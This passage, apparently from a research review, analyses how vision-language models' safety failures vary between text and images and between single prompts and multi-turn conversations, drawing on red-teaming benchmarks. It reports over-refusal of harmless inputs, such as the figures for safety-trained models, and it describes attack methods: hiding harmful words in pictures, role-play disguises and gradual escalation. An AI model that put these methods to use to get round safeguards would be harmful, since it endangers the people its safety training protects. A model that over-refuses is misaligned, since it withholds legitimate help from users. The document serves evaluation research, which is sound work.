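Every model was least accurate when a safe image and safe text were unsafe together. Accuracy on these pairs was only 20–55%, compared with about 90% when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. In 34% of the errors on these pairs, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own, which suggests that it failed to combine them. In the other 66%, it had misjudged at least one of the two.

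The three columns have different correct answers, so the gaps between their scores do not reflect only the difficulty of combining inputs. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, Qwen2.5-VL 32B did better on pairs (63.5) than on images alone (60.6). Gemini 1.5 did about as well on pairs (62.2) as on text alone (62.4).

Telling the models to assess the image, the text and then the two together raised GPT-4o's F1 score on image-text pairs from 45.8 to 54.4, so the model had been missing some combinations it could recognise. The same instruction changed the scores of both Gemini models and Qwen2.5-VL 32B by one point or less.

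The problem can also occur without images. In the causal-tracing study, the three models correctly judged 43, 39 and 28 of the 57 pairs that differ by one word. When a written caption replaced the picture, they judged 42, 38 and 24 correctly. A text-only test with those captions would have produced about as many failures. The modality gap cannot explain the errors that remain without an image.

A high score does not prove that a model combined the image and the text either. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues audited five other benchmarks and found that many of the answers in each could be predicted from the image alone. In one, MSSBench, every photo had the same label whatever the user asked. They therefore built a dataset in which danger depends on both the scene and the request, so a rule based on only one input can identify the unsafe case in at most half of the groups. A simple classifier using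 Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states identified it in 95.8% of groups.

The model therefore contained the information needed for a correct judgment. But a classifier still scored 93.0% when given separate internal states for the image and the text, computed without any interaction between the two. Neither result shows that the model uses the information when it replies.

Recognising the danger and refusing the request are separate steps for a model. Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals in two models under instructions that stressed either harmlessness or helpfulness. The Gemini 1.5 figures are historical because Google has long since replaced that model.

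| Model and instruction | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

For Gemini 1.5, the helpful instruction cut over-blocking of borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4%, but it also cut refusal of unsafe content from 90.8% to 53.9%. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that such instructions change how readily a model refuses overall instead of helping it distinguish unsafe content from borderline content. Gemini's results only partly support this, because the gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and borderline pairs widened from 28 points to 44. Qwen2.5-VL 32B got worse on all three kinds of pair under the helpful instruction.

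The images were the same under both instructions, so a difference in how the images entered the model cannot explain the 37-point fall in Gemini's refusals of unsafe pairs.

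## Violation rates with and without images

In several open models, researchers have found that the same harmful request succeeds more often with an image than without one, mostly when the harmful words are moved from the typed message into the picture. In a matched test of four commercially available models, however, adding an image made little difference on average, and some models were slightly safer with one.

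### When the harmful words move into the picture

In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) built software that turns a text-only safety test into an image test. It moves the words that make a prompt harmful into a picture and leaves the rest as typed text. They converted four sets of harmful prompts, covering cyberattacks, misuse of code-running tools, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, and tried them on four open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters.

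All four models refused less often when the harmful words were in the image. The drop was large for the medical prompts, which the models had handled well as text. It was smaller for the cyberattack and hate speech prompts, because the models already didn't refuse those reliably as text.

A model that can't read the picture might give a confused reply that looks safe, so Downer and colleagues compared refusals only among prompts the model understood. They counted a prompt as understood if the model either refused it or gave a relevant answer. They also converted a set of harmless prompts as a control. The models understood nearly all of these as text, but noticeably fewer once the key words were in a picture.

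The check makes the comparison of refusals fairer, but it also means that refusals can fall without the overall violation rate rising. The table illustrates this with 100 invented prompts.

| Outcome | Text only | Words in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60 | 20 |
| Gave harmful help | 40 | 30 |
| Misunderstood | 0 | 50 |
| Refusals among understood prompts | 60% | 40% |
| Violations among all prompts | 40% | 30% |

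In this example, the image weakens refusals but still lowers the violation rate, because the model misreads half the prompts. A model with equally weak refusals that read images more accurately would be more dangerous. Text2VLM is therefore better evidence of how these models behave once they have read an image than of how often they cause harm.

Some flaws in the test probably make the effect look smaller than it is. The check counts a prompt as understood even if the model refuses without having read the picture. The software also left at least one harmful phrase in the typed text, where the model's usual safeguards could catch it, in a quarter of the 80 converted prompts that a person reviewed. Another flaw could make the effect look either smaller or larger. The software shortens any prompt over 200 characters before converting it, while the text baseline uses the original, so long prompts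 differ in wording as well as format.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports violation rates with and without images. The researchers took 100 samples from FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as pictures of text. They gave three open reasoning models each request both as typed text and as a picture, always with a short safety reminder.

| Model | ASR, harm in text | ASR, harm in image | Difference in points |
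|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% | +51.5 |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% | +13.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% | +19.0 |

The reminder stated that the input was harmful and that the model should refuse. A real product could not add this message to every request, because the model would then refuse harmless ones too. The table therefore shows how well an explicit warning works in each format, which is not quite the same as how safe the models are in ordinary use.

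For LLaVA-CoT, most of the gap between text and images comes from the reminder. Without it, the attack success rate was 55.6% for text and 70.1% for images, a difference of 14.5 points. Adding the reminder eliminated the text violations but only about a quarter of the image violations. Yousaf and colleagues also tried five other reminders, some of which told the model to treat words in a picture as if the user had typed them. The best still left a success rate of 25.2% for LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% for R1-OneVision.

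MiMo-VL's result is the clearest of the three. LLaVA-CoT's text test included no image, and without one the model does not use its multimodal thinking mode, so the comparison changed how the model reasoned as well as where the harmful words were. With only 100 samples, R1-OneVision's gap is imprecise. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 points, nearly as large as the gap.

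Further training can remove most of this weakness. Yousaf and colleagues trained LLaVA-CoT on about 4,000 examples, using safe answers the model had written itself under guidance. Its attack success rate on FigStep fell from 81.2% to 2.0%, so the model could evidently refuse requests written as pictures. The improvement only partly carried over to BeaverTails-V, another set of harmful image requests, where the rate of harmful replies fell from 61.8% to 30.0%.

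The model's average over-refusal rate also rose from 30.7% to 55.9% on two tests of harmless inputs that look sensitive, such as a basketball photo with the word "Shoot!!". Training on VLGuard, an older dataset, cut the average attack success rate on two image tests to 0.5% but raised over-refusal to 93.2%.

### When both inputs include an image

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful pairs of images and text in ten languages. In about half, the harm lies mainly in the image. In the rest, the typed request is harmful and the image is harmless but relevant. Every item includes an image, so the benchmark can compare harm that lies mainly in the image with harm in the text, but it cannot measure the effect of adding an image to a text prompt.

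Across 11 open models, attacks succeeded more often when the harm was in the text (47.18%) than when it was in the image (32.25%). The gap was largest for the Qwen2-VL models, where the success rates were 69.77% for text and 37.39% for images. For Llama 3.2 Vision, both rates were just under 23%.

These averages are poor evidence that images are safer, because the two halves contain different requests from different sources. The next table breaks down the English and Chinese results for one model, InternVL3.5, by request source.

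| Source of requests | ASR, harm mainly in image | ASR, harm mainly in text |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 46.35% | 4.61% |
| Newly written for the benchmark | 24.02% | 61.00% |
| All sources | 33.34% | 49.20% |

On requests adapted from VLGuard, the model failed ten times as often when the harm was in the image as when it was in the text. But on the newly written requests, it failed two and a half times as often when the harm was in the text. The overall result mostly reflects the new requests, which make up about two thirds of the text half, and a different mix of sources could have reversed it.

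Whether harmful images or harmful text succeed more often also depends on the language. Shi and colleagues tested three stronger models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemini 3. In English and Chinese, the average attack success rate was 25.00% when the harmful content was in the image and 17.56% when it was in the text. In the other eight languages, it was 21.89% for images and 29.75% for text. A developer who tested only in English would conclude that images were the bigger problem for these models, even though the opposite might be true in Finnish or Arabic.

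Shi and colleagues suggest that models understand pictures better in English and Chinese, so they more often recognize the harmful request in a picture and comply with it. In other languages, a model may misread the words in the picture and give an answer that is safe only because it is off topic. Typed requests are easier to understand, so having less safety training in those languages matters more. This explanation fits the pattern, but the benchmark doesn't measure comprehension separately.

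Comparing types of picture is more useful, because the benchmark presents the image-based harm in three corresponding forms. For the 11 open models, attacks succeeded 21.21% of the time with pictures alone, 35.49% with text shown as an image, and 40.05% with the two combined. The order was the same for the stronger models, at 15.80%, 19.40% and 32.33%. The choice of pictures can therefore roughly double the reported violation rate for images.

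### When a text test misses damage from training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on their own data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) examined what happens when that data is harmful. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, 150 as text and 250 with an image.

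Another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 (none) to 100 (severe), and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. After the training, the average score on questions with images was 70.71, up from 1.37, and the average on text-only questions was 41.19. In the version of the training that adjusted the fewest parameters, the scores were 39.12 with images and 1.19 on text, so a text-only test of that version would have shown almost no sign of damage.

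These are severity scores, not violation rates, so a score of 70.71 does not mean that 70.71% of answers broke a policy. The text and image questions also differed, and one set may have given the model more opportunities to answer harmfully. The 39.12 figure is uncertain because the paper reports the same score and margin for a separate experiment in which only 10% of the training data was harmful, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

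Even so, the images probably contributed to a gap this large. All the harmful training examples contained a photograph, so the model may have learned to associate pictures with harmful answers. If so, a model trained on harmful text could show more damage in a text test than in an image test. Companies that fine-tune a model on images should therefore repeat the safety tests with images afterwards, even if the original model behaved equally well with and without them.

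### Appen's matched scenarios

The best evidence that images don't generally raise violation rates comes from Appen, a company that supplies training data and human evaluation to AI developers. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 experienced testers write 363 scenarios about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. The testers wrote each scenario once as text and once as text with an image, using the same attack strategy. The average attack success rate across four models was 35% for text and 31% with images, although the researchers had expected images to make attacks more effective.

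*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Translators also put all the scenarios into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated every reply in that language from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), without knowing which model wrote it or whether the prompt included an image. The table shows attack success rates.

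| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

Across both languages, the violation rate was 26.0% with text and 24.4% with images. In English, the two rates differed by about one percentage point for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni, while the rate for Mistral's Pixtral Large was about ten points lower with images. For these models and scenarios, a text-only test would have estimated the violation rate with images well or overstated it.

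The test could still have missed a modest effect, so it does not prove that the formats are equally safe. If each of the 363 scenarios counted as one trial, the margin of error for GPT-5's one-point difference would be roughly 6 points, though pairing the scenarios should narrow that somewhat. The result does make a difference as large as those in Yousaf and colleagues' experiment very unlikely for GPT-5 on these scenarios.

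Ford and colleagues also counted any rating above 1 as a success, including a 2, which the scale describes as minor, negligible harm. An answer that raters found slightly distasteful therefore counted the same as one that could get someone killed. This raises all the rates, so Pixtral Large's 55.4% does not measure the share of replies that were seriously dangerous.

The same rule applied to text and images, so it does not necessarily distort the comparison between them. But it could hide a difference in severity if images led to equally many harmful replies but worse ones. The researchers checked this with a model of the full five-point ratings. Compared with image prompts, text prompts had 15% higher odds of a worse rating for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% higher odds for Pixtral Large and 12% lower odds for GPT-5. Qwen Omni showed no clear difference. The severity results point in the same direction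 as the success rates, and neither shows that images generally make models less safe.

Changing the language usually affected violation rates more than adding an image did. GPT-5's overall rate fell from 18.1% in English to 11.2% in Spanish, and Pixtral Large's fell from 50.5% to 32.0%. Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making it the least safe of the four in Spanish, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed. Different people rated the two languages, so some of the differences may reflect stricter or more lenient raters, but that alone would not easily explain why Qwen Omni's rate rose while GPT-5's and Pixtral Large's fell.

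Ford and colleagues argue that models process verbal and visual attacks through different mechanisms, because role-play and similar verbal strategies succeeded less often in Spanish than in English, while attacks built on a harmful picture succeeded more often. The evidence for this is weaker than the rest. Only 63 of the 363 scenarios used a harmful picture, and the overall success rate with images fell in Spanish for three of the four models. The researchers also acknowledge they can't fully rule out that the translated role-play was less persuasive than the original English.

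### Conflicting figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), which Appen released in February, between these two studies, compares the older and newer models. Some of its figures differ from those in the other studies, and it gives two very different pairs of rates for GPT-4o.

| Source of the GPT-4o figures | Text | With image |
|---|---|---|
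| 2025 study | 30% | 8% |
| February 2026, main text | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| February 2026, appendix | 30% | 9% |
| May 2026 | 30.1% | 8.4% |

The figures of about 30% and 8% are almost certainly the right ones to use. Three of the four sources support them, and the February paper describes GPT-4o as more vulnerable to text, which contradicts the rates in its own main text. The 6.7% probably comes from the 2025 study, where it is a statistical model's estimate of GPT-4o's vulnerability across both formats. The February paper's rates for two other older models also match that study's estimates. The 4.3% has no obvious source, so the conflict is not fully resolved.

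The newer models' rates also differ between the two 2026 papers. In the February paper, GPT-5's success rates were 26.2% for text and 27.4% with images, compared with 17.7% and 18.6% in the May paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 20% and 19%, compared with 11.6% and 10.9%. Neither paper explains the change. The February study used 12 English-speaking raters, and the May study used nine of the 12 available to it, chosen to match the Spanish-speaking group in age and gender.

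Dropping three raters could explain the whole difference, but only if those three were unusually strict. Assuming both papers used the same replies, the three would have had to rate about 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 18% for the other nine. If that is what happened, a few raters' views of what counts as mild harm can raise a model's published violation rate by half. The comparison between text and images depends much less on who the raters are. With either group, GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rates each differed by only about a point between the two formats.

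The choice of raters and languages also determines whether GPT-5 looks like an improvement on GPT-4o. In the February paper, GPT-5's overall rate is 8 points higher than GPT-4o's. In the May paper, it is lower, at 14.7% compared with 19.2%, but the GPT-4o figure covers only English, while the GPT-5 figure is an average over English and Spanish. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%, only slightly below GPT-4o's.

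The average stayed stable while the rates with and without images changed substantially in opposite directions. In the May figures, the English success rate for text fell from 30.1% with GPT-4o to 17.7% with GPT-5, while the rate with images rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. Stricter raters would have tended to raise both rates, rather than lower one and raise the other, and the February figures show the same two changes. Someone who followed only the text score would have thought the model was much safer and missed that the violation rate with images had more than doubled.

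The February paper reports that GPT-5 gave fewer outright refusals than GPT-4o, which may be one contributing factor. The two formats now have similar rates partly because GPT-5 lost an advantage GPT-4o had with images. A small gap between formats therefore doesn't always mean progress, and it may not last into the next model version.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the testers put in the image. Of Appen's 363 image prompts, 211 paired harmful typed text with a harmless image, so the model could still recognise the danger from the text. Only 89 put the harmful text in the image, as Text2VLM and FigStep do. A test that mostly uses harmful typed text should give results close to those of a text-only test, unless adding an image changes how readily the model refuses.

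While developing *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in other image benchmarks. In many test items, the typed question already reveals the risk in the picture. A model can then refuse without looking at the image, and training on text alone appears to make it about as safe with images as training on both images and text. Such tests can therefore make image safety look better than it is. The researchers built more than 2,000 image-text pairs in which the text does not reveal the risk, and these were difficult for both open models and GPT-4o.

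In Appen's May study, attacks that put the harmful words in the image succeeded less often than attacks that paired harmful text with a harmless image. The testers wrote different scenarios for each type, so the placement of the words may not explain the difference. But the result shows that moving harmful words into an image does not guarantee a successful attack on these models.

The quality of the matching also varies. The text and image versions of an Appen scenario are close but not identical. In one pair, the text version names a pop singer and asks for private information about her, while the image version shows a photograph and refers to "the person in this picture". A model that declines to identify people from photographs would refuse the second request for a reason unrelated to the harm. Such differences could make the image versions look safer than they would if the pairs matched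 exactly.

Without matching, a comparison can produce almost any result, as the results from different sources in *Lingua-SafetyBench* show. Ford and colleagues found that success rates varied more between scenarios than between models, even though the models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Pixtral Large. Two tests may therefore show different effects of images simply because one has harder requests in its image half.

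The same limitation applies to developers' own scores. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports the share of replies that are not unsafe on a test of disallowed requests that combine text with an image. The card's text-only tests use different prompts, so the difference between the text and image scores would not show the effect of adding an image. The image scores are useful for comparing GPT-5 with other OpenAI models on the same test.

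Differences between the models may explain the remaining disagreement. Text2VLM, Yousaf and colleagues' comparison and the fine-tuning study all used open models, most of them fairly small, whereas Appen reached all its models through their developers' online services. Those services may filter images before they reach the model, which Appen could not check. Larger developers may also have done more safety training with images.

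However, the difference between open and commercial models is not consistent. Pixtral Large has downloadable weights and was safer with images in Appen's test. On *Lingua-SafetyBench*, image-based harmful requests in English and Chinese succeeded against Gemini 3, a closed model, 24.67% of the time, compared with 14.67% for text-based ones. The two sets of requests were not matched, so the images may not explain the gap, but it is a reason not to assume that commercial models are immune. Downer and colleagues expected the leading closed models to read the study's pictures more easily, but did not test any of those models.

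A model that reads images better could have a higher or lower violation rate. It may recognise the danger in a harmful picture and refuse, or it may give help that a weaker model could not. Appen did not check whether models understood its image prompts, so some of the safe replies may have resulted from misunderstanding. A control like Text2VLM's, with harmless requests in the same visual form, would show how often that happens.

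Finally, the studies define failure differently. Text2VLM counts a relevant answer without refusal phrases, Yousaf and colleagues have a language model decide whether the reply complied with a harmful request, and Appen counts anything that a person rates as even mildly harmful. A reply that describes a dangerous picture in general terms, with no practical help, might count as a failure under one definition but not another. If models give more such replies to images than to text, the choice of definition could create or hide a gap between the formats. Grading the same paired replies under all three definitions would show how much of the disagreement between the studies' results comes from grading, and Appen's published ratings would be a convenient place to start.

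## Conversations that include images

People often send a vision-language model a photograph and then discuss it over several turns. A developer who has tested only text conversations and single prompts with images doesn't know the violation rate for conversations that include images, because an image's effect may depend on the conversation around it. A model might recognise a hazard when someone asks about a picture directly, but overlook it three turns later.

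### Interaction effects

An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. With turns and images as the factors, it takes four violation rates to calculate:

interaction = p(conversation, image) − p(conversation, text) − p(single, image) + p(single, text)

These invented rates show how large it can be.

| | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1% | 3% |
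| Conversation | 4% | 20% |

Holding a conversation adds 3 percentage points on its own, and attaching an image adds 2. If the two effects added up, the rate for conversations with images would be 6%. It is 20%, an interaction of 14 points. A developer who tested only the other three formats and added up the effects would expect less than a third of the true rate.

The interaction can also be zero or negative. Its sign may depend on whether the tester adds the effects or multiplies them. In the example, a conversation multiplies the rate by four and an image by three, so multiplying the effects predicts 12% for the two together. A true rate of 10% would be above the additive prediction but below the multiplicative one. The comparisons below use percentage points.

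Real tests have found interactions between other factors, such as images and language. In Appen's matched scenarios, Ford and colleagues found that images had a clear effect on only one of four models in English, but on all four in Spanish.

### How SafeMT adds turns to image requests

In *SafeMT* (October 2025), Zhu, Dai and colleagues measured how violation rates change as the conversation around an image gets longer. They collected 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, taking some from four existing datasets and writing the rest. The requests cover 17 scenarios, including malware, fraud and financial advice. Three commercial models expanded every request into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns about the same image, using familiar disguises such as role-play or a change of topic. The resulting 8,000 dialogues and the 2,000 original requests make up the 10,000 test items.

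In the dialogues the paper prints, the assistant's earlier replies are prewritten, and the tested model answers only the last message. A longer dialogue therefore gives the model more context but no extra chances to fail. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and agreed with human labels 89% of the time.

The table shows the attack success rate for all 17 models.

| Model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
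|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.0% | 42.2% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.7% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.5% | 47.2% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 18.9% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 13.7% | 24.7% | 42.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
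| InternVL3 8B | 13.3% | 25.5% | 47.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| InternVL3 78B | 12.7% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 29.7% | 38.0% | 50.9% | 50.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 15.9% | 33.0% | 44.9% | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 18.9% | 31.5% | 42.8% | 44.7% | 49.3% |
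| Qwen2-VL 72B | 16.2% | 30.1% | 37.3% | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.8% | 32.9% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 21.8% | 38.6% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 51.3% |
| Average | 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

Every model had a higher failure rate at eight turns than on a single prompt, and nearly half of the average increase came between one turn and two. That initial increase ranged from 1 point for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which already had the highest single-prompt rate, to almost 27 points for Gemma 3 27B.

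The requests are also disguised in the dialogues, so the change from one turn to two doesn't isolate the effect of length. The 16-point rise between two and eight turns is better evidence about length, because both use disguised requests.

The rates in conversation are probably higher than they would be in practice, because Zhu and colleagues edited refusals out of the dialogues, so the tested model continues a conversation in which the assistant never refused. In the Amazon study of automated conversations, those with an early refusal usually stayed safe afterward. The starting requests taken from existing datasets were also ones that three open models had "successfully intercepted". If this means that those models refused them, the selection would lower the single-prompt rates and exaggerate the rise, at least for similar models.

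The definition of an unsafe answer is also broad. An answer to a health, legal or financial question counts as unsafe unless it states that it isn't professional advice. Every model failed on more than 65% of the financial items, and some of those failures may be sensible answers without a disclaimer.

SafeMT can't show what images contribute, because all its prompts, even the single-turn ones, include an image. In a side test on 14 open models, four-turn role-play attacks with a relevant picture succeeded 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 33.2% for four-turn attacks with random visual noise. This hints that the content of the image matters, but the two sets contain different dialogues, and the test has no image-free comparison, since noise is also an image.

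### The Safety Index and the moderator

Zhu and colleagues also combine the results into a Safety Index, which is meant to penalise models that fail early or behave inconsistently:

SI = (1 − Σ wₖ × ASRₖ) × (1 − mean σ)

ASRₖ is the attack success rate at k turns, and its weight wₖ is proportional to e^(−k). For each request, σ is the standard deviation of the model's results (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) from the shortest dialogue in which the attack succeeded to the longest one tested. A higher index is supposed to mean a safer model. Llama 3.2 90B scored highest, at 0.708, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B lowest, at 0.445.

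The index is a poor guide to safety in long conversations, and the separate rates in the table are more useful. With k as the number of turns, the single prompt gets about 70% of the weight and the eight-turn dialogue less than 0.1%. The penalty for inconsistency can also result in a higher score for a model that fails more often. Suppose a model handles a request safely as a single prompt but fails at two, four, six and eight turns. Its results are consistent from the first failure onwards, so it scores 0.70 on that request. A model that fails only at two turns scores 0.42, although it is safe in four of the five formats.

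To reduce the failures, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model as a dialogue safety moderator. It reads the conversation and image, infers what the user wants, and adds the relevant safety rules to the system prompt. They report marked improvements for every open model they tried except the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which improved only after further training in following instructions. They give the sizes of these gains only in charts.

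The moderator helped most on questions that call for a professional licence, where reminding a model to add a disclaimer can turn a failure into a pass. It also made some models refuse too often, especially the two Llama 3.2 models. The training and test dialogues both came from SafeMT, so the gains may be smaller on attacks from other sources.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, a follow-up with the same first author, found that models given safety training on single questions about images still produced harmful content in dialogues. Good results on single prompts with images are therefore weak evidence of safety in conversations about images.

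### Missed danger and needless refusal

A model could pass SafeMT by refusing everything. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, published in January 2026, address this by pairing each unsafe conversation with a safe one about the same photograph. The conversations have three user turns and come in two kinds:

- In escalation dialogues, the first two turns are the same in both versions, and only the third reveals whether the user means harm.
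- In context-switch dialogues, the first turn states a harmful aim or a harmless one, and the next two turns are the same in both versions.

One set uses a photograph of people near a cliff edge. In the unsafe escalation dialogue, the questions gradually move towards how to cause a fall. The safe version ends with a question about safety equipment for hikers.

The benchmark tests whether a model fails to notice that a conversation has become unsafe and keeps helping, and whether it treats a harmless user as a threat. GPT-5-mini scores unsafe dialogues from 1 to 5 for safety awareness and safe dialogues from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The tested model gets a low safety score if it helps with the harmful aim or gives a blanket refusal before any danger is apparent. It gets a 1 for helpfulness if it refuses without justification in a safe dialogue. The benchmark reports average scores rather than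 violation rates.

The table shows six of the 15 models. The scores combine the image dialogues with text-only versions of them.

| Model | Escalation, safety | Escalation, helpfulness | Context switch, safety | Context switch, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
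| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 2.48 | 3.30 | 2.10 | 2.97 |

Claude Opus 4.5 detected escalation most often, but in context-switch dialogues it was less helpful to harmless users than any other model in the table. GPT-5.2 was the most helpful in both kinds of dialogue but missed more of the gradual escalation than the Claude models did. A test that scored only unsafe conversations would not have shown Opus's lower helpfulness to harmless users.

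The models made the same two errors when answering multiple-choice questions about what the user wanted. In escalation dialogues, Qwen3-VL-32B identified 93.7% of the harmless aims but only 56.1% of the harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 erred slightly towards suspicion, identifying 77.3% of the harmless aims and 82.7% of the harmful ones. When the user stated the harmful aim at the start, Qwen identified 84.5% of the harmful aims, so much of its difficulty was in noticing a gradual change.

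Liu and colleagues tried five existing safeguards on Qwen3-VL-8B, and none fixed both problems. A short fixed instruction added to every request raised safety scores the most, from 2.42 to 3.74 in escalation dialogues, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It made the model more cautious, but in context-switch dialogues it reduced the share of harmful aims that the model identified, from 76.2% to 54.0%.

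The GPT and Claude models generally scored higher on safety in conversations with the image than in the text-only versions, though often lower on helpfulness. This could mean that seeing the scene helps strong models recognise danger. However, the software that removed the images also replaced specific objects and places with general categories, so the text versions may have sounded less dangerous. The benchmark has no single-turn versions, so it can't show whether images have a different effect in conversations than in single prompts.

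### Studies that come close to testing both

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, reran 756 unsafe image conversations without the images, and the number of turns with a highly harmful reply fell from 652 to 411. This probably exaggerates the difference, because they had selected conversations in which the attacks worked with images. They had no single-turn comparison.

Deng and colleagues tested newer models in conversations with users who mean no harm. In their everyday tasks, the share of conversations handled safely ranged from 2.9% for the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B to 92.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also served as the grader. Replacing the photographs with written descriptions made 14 of the 16 models safer and raised the average share by about 9.5 points. Deleting the photographs without replacing them made all 16 less safe, by up to 41.4 points, because the remaining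 text often left out the hazard. Some of the benefit of the descriptions may come from their writers' choices about which details to mention.

Merging each conversation into one message with its images lowered the average score by 1.2 points. If the effects of merging the conversation and replacing its images with written descriptions simply added up, making both changes would raise the score by about 8 points over the original conversation. Deng and colleagues' main results don't include that combination, so we don't know how the two changes interact.

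In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing every combination of text or image input with single or multiple turns. They tested six models on the same 200 harmful goals, sending each goal as a single text prompt and as a single picture of the text. They also ran conversations of up to ten turns, either entirely in text or switching between the types of input that each model accepts. They counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied.

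| | Text only | With other input types |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 3.1% | At most about 3.5% (image) |
| Conversation, gradual escalation | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Conversation, sustained pressure | 27.5% | 24.1% |

Wang and colleagues don't report success rates for single images, so the 3.5% is an upper limit calculated from the refusal rates. Using that limit, the interaction is between about −1 and −5 points for gradual escalation and between 0 and −4 for sustained pressure. Neither range is evidence that the two formats together are much worse than their separate effects would predict.

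The large gap between single prompts and conversations may have other causes, such as extra attempts. Single prompts rewritten up to ten times, with no conversation history, succeeded 74.8% of the time. Extra attempts matter less for the interaction, which compares text with other inputs at the same number of attempts.

This result may not hold for ordinary photographs, because the images contain only the attacker's words and the model never has to interpret a scene. The last column also doesn't isolate the effect of images, because four of the six models received audio and video as well during the switching conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o received only text and images, and gradual escalation worked less often on both with switching than without it (11% against 13% for Claude, and 20% against 28% for GPT-4o).

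### The missing comparison

The next table shows which of the four formats each study covers.

| Study | Single text | Single with image | Text conversation | Conversation with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMT | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MTMCS-Bench | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| LLaVAShield | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DailySafe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MUSE | Yes | Refusal rate only | Yes | Mixed with audio and video for four models |

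None of these studies reports a violation rate for the same requests in all four formats, using images that carry information of their own. SafeMT's requests would be a good starting point because they have already been run with images, both as single prompts and as dialogues. A tester would need to replace each image with a written description and run both again as text, using the same grader. The descriptions should contain what a viewer could see without pointing out the danger. Leaving refusals in the dialogues and using the same disguises in the single prompts would also make the effect of multiple turns easier to interpret.

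*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) already uses this kind of design, testing every combination of speech and text for the conversation history and the latest message. It measures ability rather than safety, and for five of the six models the interval around the interaction between history format and message format includes zero.

An interaction is hard to measure with precision because its estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates. With the rates in the invented example and 200 independent requests per format, the margin of error would be about 7 points, small enough to detect an interaction of 14 points but not one of 5. With SafeMT's 2,000 requests, the margin would be about 2 points.

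## Combining and reporting scores for different formats

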